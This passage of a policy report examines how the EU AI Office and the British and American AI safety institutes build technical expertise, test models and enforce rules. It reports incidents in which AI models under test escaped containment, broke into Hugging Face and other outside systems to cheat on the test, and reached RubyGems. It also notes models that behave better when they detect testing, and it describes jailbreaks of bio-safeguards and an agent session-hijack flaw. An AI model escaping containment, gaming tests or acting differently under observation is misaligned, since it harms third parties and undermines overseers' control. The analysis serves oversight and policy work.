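The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this balance was an unspoken political wish, not a rule, but it still shrinks the pool of candidates. Many Europeans who know the subject have moved to the United States or live in cities such as London and Paris. Applications take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the AI Office in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays above the usual civil service rates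 and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

The AI Office had a legal duty with a deadline, but the British institute, which had no AI law to apply, hired faster. This counts against the argument that drafting helps an agency win technical posts by creating such a duty. A legal duty may persuade a finance ministry to pay for a post, but it doesn't change the pay scale or the citizenship rules.

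The office did attract some specialists. Jan Brauner, the first member of the safety unit, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute. All three knew the subject before they arrived, so the EU gained their knowledge by hiring them.

Two senior posts took much longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own officials. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that it was highly unlikely to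 have a top AI scientist already on its staff. The Commission then publicly advertised for someone to lead the scientific work on general-purpose AI and concentrate on testing models (advertisement quoted in Euronews 2025). Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission named someone only at the end of July 2026.

The experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, so both posts were empty throughout. Junior officials may have learned a lot at the meetings. But when the chairs argued about how much access an outside tester needs, the office had no chief scientist to take part or to remember the reasons for the outcome. Cohen and Levinthal would expect an organisation with so few people prepared to absorb such a discussion to retain little of it.

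The adviser is now Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. He works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Researchers in this field try to prove, for example, that an autonomous vehicle will stay within safe limits. Such proofs need a precise description of the system, and nobody has one for a large language model. But someone trained to ask exactly what a test has established is probably a good choice for this job.

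### What the office can demand

The AI Act gives the office three powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence. First, it can require a developer to hand over documents and information, including technical documentation and the developer's reports on its models. Second, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Third, it can require a company to fix a problem, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. A company also risks a fine if it supplies misleading information or refuses access.

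The second power matters most for technical understanding, because officials who test a model don't have to take the developer's word for the result. But according to Christoph, the office can use it only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if its scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. Without such a warning, officials have to recognise that the information is insufficient before they can run a test.

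Suppose the office asks a company how it prevents theft of its best model, and the company replies that only 12 employees can copy the files. If those employees let AI agents work under their accounts, every agent can copy the files too. The reply is true but omits the agents' access. An official who thinks only of human thieves and doesn't know how engineers now work will accept it and close the inquiry, and the office will never use its power to check for itself.

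The AI Office prefers to start with private talks with developers, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as a "first tool of choice". The Commission says it will turn to formal powers if the talks fall short, and that this approach did not change in August. The talks resemble the FDA's visits to software companies under Pre-Cert, except that the FDA could not make its volunteers answer. A developer that evades the office's questions now knows that a compulsory request may follow. The talks also resemble EPA's unrecorded contacts with industry, since outsiders can't see what a company told the office or challenge it.

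### "Simple request for information"

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties under the Act.

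The fullest account of those extra questions is Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv, summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The office asked how companies stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing their models, and how they protect the buildings and machines that hold them. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

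The office could have based some of these questions on the AI Act alone, which requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure. The questions about outside evaluators go beyond the Act and reflect the requirement that the chairs kept in the code. A year later the office was using that requirement to question companies, so it kept this part of the drafters' knowledge after they left.

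The question about recommendations is the cleverest. A company can hire excellent evaluators, give them everything they ask for, and then ignore their findings, which a question about access alone would not reveal. Whoever wrote it had thought about how a company might comply only on paper. But the writer could have been a cybersecurity specialist who had seen companies do this elsewhere, or Brauner or Grosse-Holz, who didn't need the code to know it.

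Companies seem to have found the requests demanding. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler wrote that the requests, which the office had titled "Simple request for information", were not so simple. One of his headings is "The AI Office has done its homework". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he had little reason to flatter the regulator, but he also had no reason to call the requests easy, because he sells help with them.

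Asking good questions is weaker evidence of understanding than using the answers well, because an official can write a question by rewording a clause of the code. The replies to the August requests are confidential, and the office hasn't announced finding an error in any of them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, called the requests a necessary first step that could not enforce the Act by itself.

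### Sixty part-time experts

A scientific panel helps with the office's technical work. In June, the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two years (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Their backgrounds include advanced AI, engineering and technical auditing. They advise the office and national authorities, can alert them to systemic risks, and may carry out evaluations on the office's behalf.

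The panel's first visible contribution was to the questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October 2026 and then contributed questions to the requests sent to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. News of the requests was out by 14 October, so if the panel's questions were in the first letters, its members had only a few days to write them. In a crisis, a regulator with 40 specialists gains a lot from 60 more who can react that fast.

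The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. Members discussed what their initial work should cover in each area, including evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. So nearly four months after enforcement began, they were still planning most of their work.

The FDA learned from its outside panels of the 1960s because its staff had to defend their verdicts in court. The AI Office will learn from its panel in the same way only if officials have to turn the panel's advice into decisions that a company can challenge. Otherwise much of the understanding will stay with the panel's 60 members, whose terms end in 2028.

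The Commission also needed help with the code itself. Commitment 8 requires companies to decide who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. The four responsibilities are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance, which is roughly what internal auditors do. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment. It examines each measure's wording, legal context and purpose, compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist for companies.

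This method is normal for EU lawyers, who usually interpret a text by its wording and purpose without asking its drafters what they meant. But the code was only fifteen months old, and the chairs had discussed this subject while the office's staff were in the room. A written explanation of the chairs' choices, which Chatham House had urged the office to produce, would have saved some of the work. If officials did the analysis, they now know Commitment 8 well, but if the Commission bought it, the office has a useful checklist and still depends on whoever wrote it.

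Some direct access to the models has also come through other institutions. Anthropic voluntarily offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the AI Office's parent department in the Commission. Virkkunen pointed out in June that from August the office could require access where necessary.

### Learning about Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it thought was a sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reported within days that the models had done this to cheat on the test. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

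The AI Office learned of the attack from OpenAI, which also told the public, according to Herbosch and Bastians's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). The Commission first responded publicly with a general statement that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (31 July 2026). The office then relied on the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share. By mid-October it had judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

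The office noticed that the documents were insufficient because the companies had left something out. This is a small success on the third of the five questions, but it took more than two months. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had already published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August. METR does not draft rules, but it has years of practice in testing such models.

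The office did worse with an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report that the AI Act requires (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but a regulator learns from it only about the incidents that companies report.

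The October requests look like a response to this. The office asked the two companies about every time their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. A question limited to Hugging Face would have been easier to answer but would have missed another case like RubyGems. Here the office seems to have learned from an incident, as OSHA learned from accidents on construction sites.

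### A law about products

The incidents also exposed a gap in the AI Act that better technical understanding in the AI Office could not have closed. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation. Its central terms are "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and it exempts research. Drafters of a law on lifts or toys can assume that the danger begins when a customer gets the product, but a model that can break out of a test may do harm months before anyone can buy it.

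If a model already on sale in Europe escapes during testing and damages a hospital's computers in Portugal, the company clearly owes the AI Office a report. If an unfinished model does the same, whether the company owes a report depends on how lawyers read the Act, even though the unfinished model is probably more capable and more dangerous. Herbosch and Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

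The Commission says it does not need new law. In September a spokesperson was asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission argues that developers must assess and reduce the risks of an advanced model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That reading would cover the unfinished model in the example. It also fits the purpose of the rules, since a duty to prevent loss of control would be odd if it began only after release. But a company facing a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover will test the reading in court, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised doubt about it in October.

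The chairs of the code could not change the Act, however well they understood testing, but they could write commitments for the companies that signed. Those commitments may now be the office's best tool. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to reassess risks after a serious incident, to report cyber incidents, and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies have kept these promises. He also thought regulators should spell out what they might require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has solved the problem. Officials would need to understand testing to impose that remedy, because developers will object, sometimes correctly, that some tests are useless without an internet connection.

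Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He told Soares that the Commission must provide all three so the office can act immediately.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

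The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over online platforms. Christoph points out that the team on that case was larger and could draw on years of competition law, while the AI Office has no earlier cases. Its staff must now decide whether each company has listed every breach, and after the unreported incident in May they have good reason not to take OpenAI's list on trust.

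## AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States: learning by testing

The EU's AI Office has wide legal powers over the developers of advanced models, but only about 40 specialists to use them. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot order a company to do anything, yet it employs more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States set up a similar body in the same month as Britain. Neither institute has written binding rules, so their staff must have learned what they know in some other way.

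### Understand first, legislate later

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind chatbots. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, his department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. In October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He doubted that anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and promised that the government would learn to test the models itself. A week later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

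In the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government called understanding what advanced models could do "the first step" and said rules would draw on this later. The institute would not regulate AI or certify any model as safe.

Ministers also had a practical reason to delay legislation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government told a committee of MPs that passing a law takes about a year on average, while the next set of models was due within six months. It accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

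Sunak's doubt about regulating AI before understanding it was reasonable, since the EU's AI Act required standardised tests that did not exist. But his argument could justify waiting indefinitely, because each new model can do things that nobody has studied yet. A government that wants to understand AI first must eventually decide that it understands enough, and Britain never said what would count as enough.

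### Hiring people who already knew

By August 2025 the AI Security Institute had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. It now says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its freedom from the usual civil service limits on pay and nationality helped it recruit them. It still pays less than the companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), but it can offer researchers early access to the best models and a good deal of computing power, which few employers outside the big developers have.

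The institute's understanding came first from hiring, as the FDA's did when it hired Frances Kelsey, who had a doctorate in pharmacology. Cohen and Levinthal would expect such recruits to learn quickly from testing, since someone who has built tests at OpenAI knows what to look for in Google's.

People hired from industry may also bring its assumptions with them, and some people who shape government policy take jobs in industry. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and helped to organise the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, the state agency that funds high-risk research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford did not run the institute, but his move illustrates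 that governments and developers recruit from the same small pool of people.

A small team also depends heavily on a few people. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute's technical team from the start, was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, during the institute's worst dispute over access. She stays on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

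### How a test runs

A test starts when the developer agrees to let the institute use a model, often in the last weeks before release. The two sides settle which version the testers get, for how long, and what they may publish. Ideally, testers get both a version without the usual safeguards, as the EU code's drafters wanted, and the public version, so that they can check how well the safeguards hold.

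The testers then give the model tasks. Some are questions with known answers, which a computer can mark, and others require the model to act. In a typical hacking task, testers put the model in a closed network with ordinary software tools and ask it to find a hidden piece of text that it can reach only by exploiting a weakness. The model either finds the text or fails, so the result is clear. The institute wrote a program called Inspect to run such tasks and released it for free. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it.

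A score means little without a comparison, so testers give the same tasks to earlier models and, where they can, to people. For hacking, the institute grades tasks by the experience a human would need, from beginner to expert. For biology, it is more useful to measure how much a model helps somebody with no training. Suppose 200 volunteers each write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure, half using only the internet and half using the internet and the model. Specialists mark the plans without knowing who wrote them, and find 10 workable plans in the first group and 30 in the second. Access to the model has tripled the success rate, an effect that the model's score on a biology exam would not show.

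Finally, the testers report to ministers and to the developer, which may fix the problems they found. The institute sometimes publishes a summary too, but it doesn't approve or reject the model.

This gives government staff a more direct source of knowledge than any regulator described so far normally has. FDA statisticians recalculate a company's results, but the company ran the trial. FAA engineers mostly read Boeing's analyses. The institute's staff design the experiment, run it and keep the data, so they need only the model from the company.

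Testers still have to interpret a model's failures carefully. If a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks with half an hour for each, but 31 with ten hours for each, a minister who hears only the first result will underestimate the danger, even though that result is correct. It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, because a better prompt, a better tool or more time might turn a failure into a success. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Testers who have only a week before a release will probably find less than criminals do in the year after it.

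### What the tests found

In December 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test they ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. The American testers gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 18, while the best comparison model solved 14. This modest gain could partly be luck.

Repeated tests are more informative because they show how quickly models are improving. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that the leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. During 2025 it tested the first model to complete a task that would normally need more than ten years' experience. The institute also measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. In 2026 it found that the length of hacking task that models could finish on their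 own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. No developer could have produced this series of results, because each one knows only its own models in detail.

The AI Security Institute used the same kind of comparison to measure how far open models trail closed ones. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Suppose a closed model first solved 55 of 100 hacking tasks in April. An open model released in August that also solves 55 is four months behind. The institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

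This gives officials a rough idea of how long hospitals and water companies have to fix their software. If testers find in March that a new closed model is dangerously good at breaking into computers, anyone may be able to download a similar one by autumn, whatever the first model's developer does. The estimate covers only hacking and only a few models, so the gap may be different in biology. But the institute could produce it without asking anyone's permission, because anyone can download open models and buy access to closed ones once they are released.

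### Flaws that developers had missed

Both institutes have found problems that companies overlooked, and the developers have acknowledged it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers' demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

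The British institute had meanwhile tested the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons, and had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a weakness, because a simple patch would have left similar weaknesses open. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the government's accounts for 2025–26, report that tests before release found dozens of vulnerabilities in total.

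The companies and the government published these accounts themselves, and both have an interest in showing that the arrangement works. The count of "dozens" doesn't indicate how serious the flaws were. But companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, and OpenAI's description is specific enough to be embarrassing.

The institute has also measured whether safeguards are improving. Its specialists needed about ten minutes to find a general way round one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They eventually found a way round the protections of every system they tested. If a company truthfully says that its new safeguards are 40 times harder to defeat, an official who has seen the institute's results will know that a specialist can still defeat them within a day.

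### Seventeen days

The institute never had a legal right to see a model, so all its work before release depends on companies agreeing to it. In May 2024, the Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld its models, Wired-GOV reported.

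The institute's access then improved. On 20 May 2026 a minister told the Commons that it was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the leading developers before they released their models, including Anthropic on Mythos (Westminster Brief). The institute lost that position four months later.

Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only a set of American organisations could use it. Then Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls this the institute's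 second setback in a month, since the two companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The White House changed its mind in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access had stopped for 17 days. On 12 October the British government said that the institute was evaluating the latest models after working with the developers and the US government.

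Seventeen days is a long time for an AI developer, even if it is short for a government. The institute could still have tested any model on public sale, as any customer can. But criminals would already have been able to use any flaws it found, and the institute would have had only the version with safeguards.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models, of compulsory incident reports and of any power to stop a release. The MPs praise the institute's work but note that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

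A legal power would help most against a company that didn't want to be tested. In September the obstacle was a foreign government, and a British law would have forced Anthropic to either break it or defy the White House. Britain could have threatened to keep the model off its market, but American officials might have accepted that loss. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are beyond Britain's legal reach.

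Defenders of the voluntary system can argue that it gives testers better access. Companies have given the institute unprotected versions of their models and their engineers' time, partly because its staff find useful faults and can't fine anyone. A company that faces a penalty for whatever testers discover will bring lawyers into the discussions. But Boeing cooperated with the FAA for years and still described MCAS in a way that made it sound minor. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to ask the questions that would annoy it most.

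Companies can also control what the public learns. When MPs questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne (2026) published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

### The law that has not come

Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, agreed with MPs that the country needed a law on AI. It promised to consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In February 2025, with no such law yet in place, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said in a statement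 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that its work had always centred on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and did not include deciding what counts as bias.

Britain still had no AI bill by October 2026, though pressure for one had grown after AI agents attacked government systems in several countries. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build one and its copyright law made training a leading model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought this was overstated, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued but isn't forbidden to train. That was a legal question, which the institute's scientists couldn't have settled.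 Sunak's reason for waiting had been that the technology was still too poorly understood, but Narayan didn't make that argument.

That month Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in The House magazine, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought it was, but that it should rely less on early access, which it could no longer count on.

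The institute gave its best answer a month later, on 29 November, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. He read parts of their letter aloud to MPs the next day. They told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham replied with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government also offered the institute's help to developers and other countries, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing and cyber defence, which also has to cover schools, hospitals and councils.

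The prime minister read out the assessment within a day of the institute sending it, which is rare for a technical body, and could trust that it came from people whose job is to test these models. In New York, by contrast, the officials enforcing the hiring law didn't consult the city's own technology office. The institute measures models' scores on hacking tasks itself, but evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research comes mostly from inside the company. On that question, which worried the directors most, the institute depends on developers nearly as much as the EPA depended on the owners of coke ovens.

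Burnham's third principle would give independent experts a way to check. He suggested that they might work inside the laboratories, but did not say that companies would have to let them in.

### The American institute

The American institute began with similar ambitions. President Joe Biden's administration announced it in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. NIST suits testers because it writes standards that companies mostly follow by choice and has no power to punish them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. It tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute that autumn, and then o1.

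The Biden administration also tried to require companies to give it information. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is part of the Commerce Department like NIST, proposed a quarterly reporting rule for companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or owned very large computing clusters. They would have had to report what they were training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

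Reports and tests would have strengthened each other. Suppose a company reports that its testers could not get its new model to help with a nerve agent, but the institute's testers manage it in two days. The company may have been careless, or it may have tested a different version. Either way, officials now know which of its future reports to question. They need both the report and the test to make that comparison, and without testers they have to accept the report.

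Nobody found out how well this would work, because the rule never took effect. It was based on an executive order that Biden had issued in October 2023, and it was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A statute would have been much harder to remove, and even a finished rule would have required a formal procedure to repeal.

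### What survived the change of president

The institute outlasted the order, but in a different form. Its first director left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had long used regulation "under the guise of national security". Its new mission emphasised standards and innovation instead of safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

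CAISI's staff could evidently still test models well after the change of name. They found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in the summer of 2025. That September, CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and much easier to misuse than American ones. But the US government wanted American companies to win customers, so it had an obvious interest in that result.

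The institute's authority has since shrunk. Trump's order of June 2026, which kept the review of new models voluntary, gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. The NSA's director helps to set a secret standard for hacking ability and then decides which models meet it. Participating companies give the government those models for up to 30 days before anyone outside can use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, because they have no contracts with the developers they would assess.

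The NSA employs people who understand hacking, but its secret results are of little use to a regulator in Brussels or a hospital in Ohio. Any university laboratory could read and criticise the two institutes' report on o1, so any errors had some chance of being found.

CAISI lost another leader in July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned as director after about three months. By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by PBS News. The article's sources worried about the centre's independence, though its staff formally remained in the Commerce Department.

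Reporting to the White House could make the centre more influential, as the British directors' letter shows. But a tester who works informally for politicians may find it harder to tell them something unwelcome, and outsiders may find it harder to learn whether anyone did. The FAA's specialists understood the risk to the MAX's rudder cables, but their managers overruled them.

Because no statute set out its duties, the American institute was easy to rename, redirect and bypass. But a legal mandate would not have guaranteed that its experts stayed. The FDA's drug centre has had legal duties for decades, and it lost 18 per cent of its staff in a year. Even so, the law still requires companies to file applications and the centre to review them by a deadline, and patients and investors complain when that doesn't happen. By contrast, CAISI could stop testing for a certain kind of risk without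 missing a deadline or breaking a law, and the public might never notice.

Britain's institute has no better legal protection. It has survived because prime ministers of both main parties wanted it, and on 30 November Burnham publicly credited Sunak with creating it. That support protects the institute while it lasts, but American support looked just as solid in the autumn of 2024.

The Trump administration has returned to compulsory reporting in some form. On 9 October 2026 its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times noted, though Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, whereas under the 2024 rule, officials would have learned what a company was training before it was finished.

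### When testers start to draft

Britain is now asking its testers to help with rules after all. The measures of 12 October, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), include work on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how the government should respond when AI agents cause an emergency. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

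This is close to the sequence that Sunak described in 2023, and experience of testing should improve the drafting. For example, an official without that experience might define a near miss as any case in which a model under test tried to reach the internet and was blocked, and require companies to report every one. A tester would probably object that models writing software often try to download common program libraries, which is harmless, and that one company could generate thousands of such reports on a busy day. She might suggest reporting only attempts that continue after the model has been told to stop, or that use a password nobody gave it. She could then check her records of past tests to see how many reports that wording would have produced.

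The EU's chairs had no such records when they drafted the code, and neither did the CAC's officials when they demanded "true and accurate" answers. Testers still have to get the law right, and they may be poor judges of what a small company can afford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for private firms that test AI, and the national accreditation service could then certify those firms. They concede that this would go beyond the institute's present role as a research body, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

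The new work could also damage the arrangement that produced the expertise. Companies have shown the institute their unfinished models on the understanding that it is not a regulator. Once they expect its findings to lead to new duties for them, they have a reason to show it less, and they can do so until Parliament gives it a right of access.
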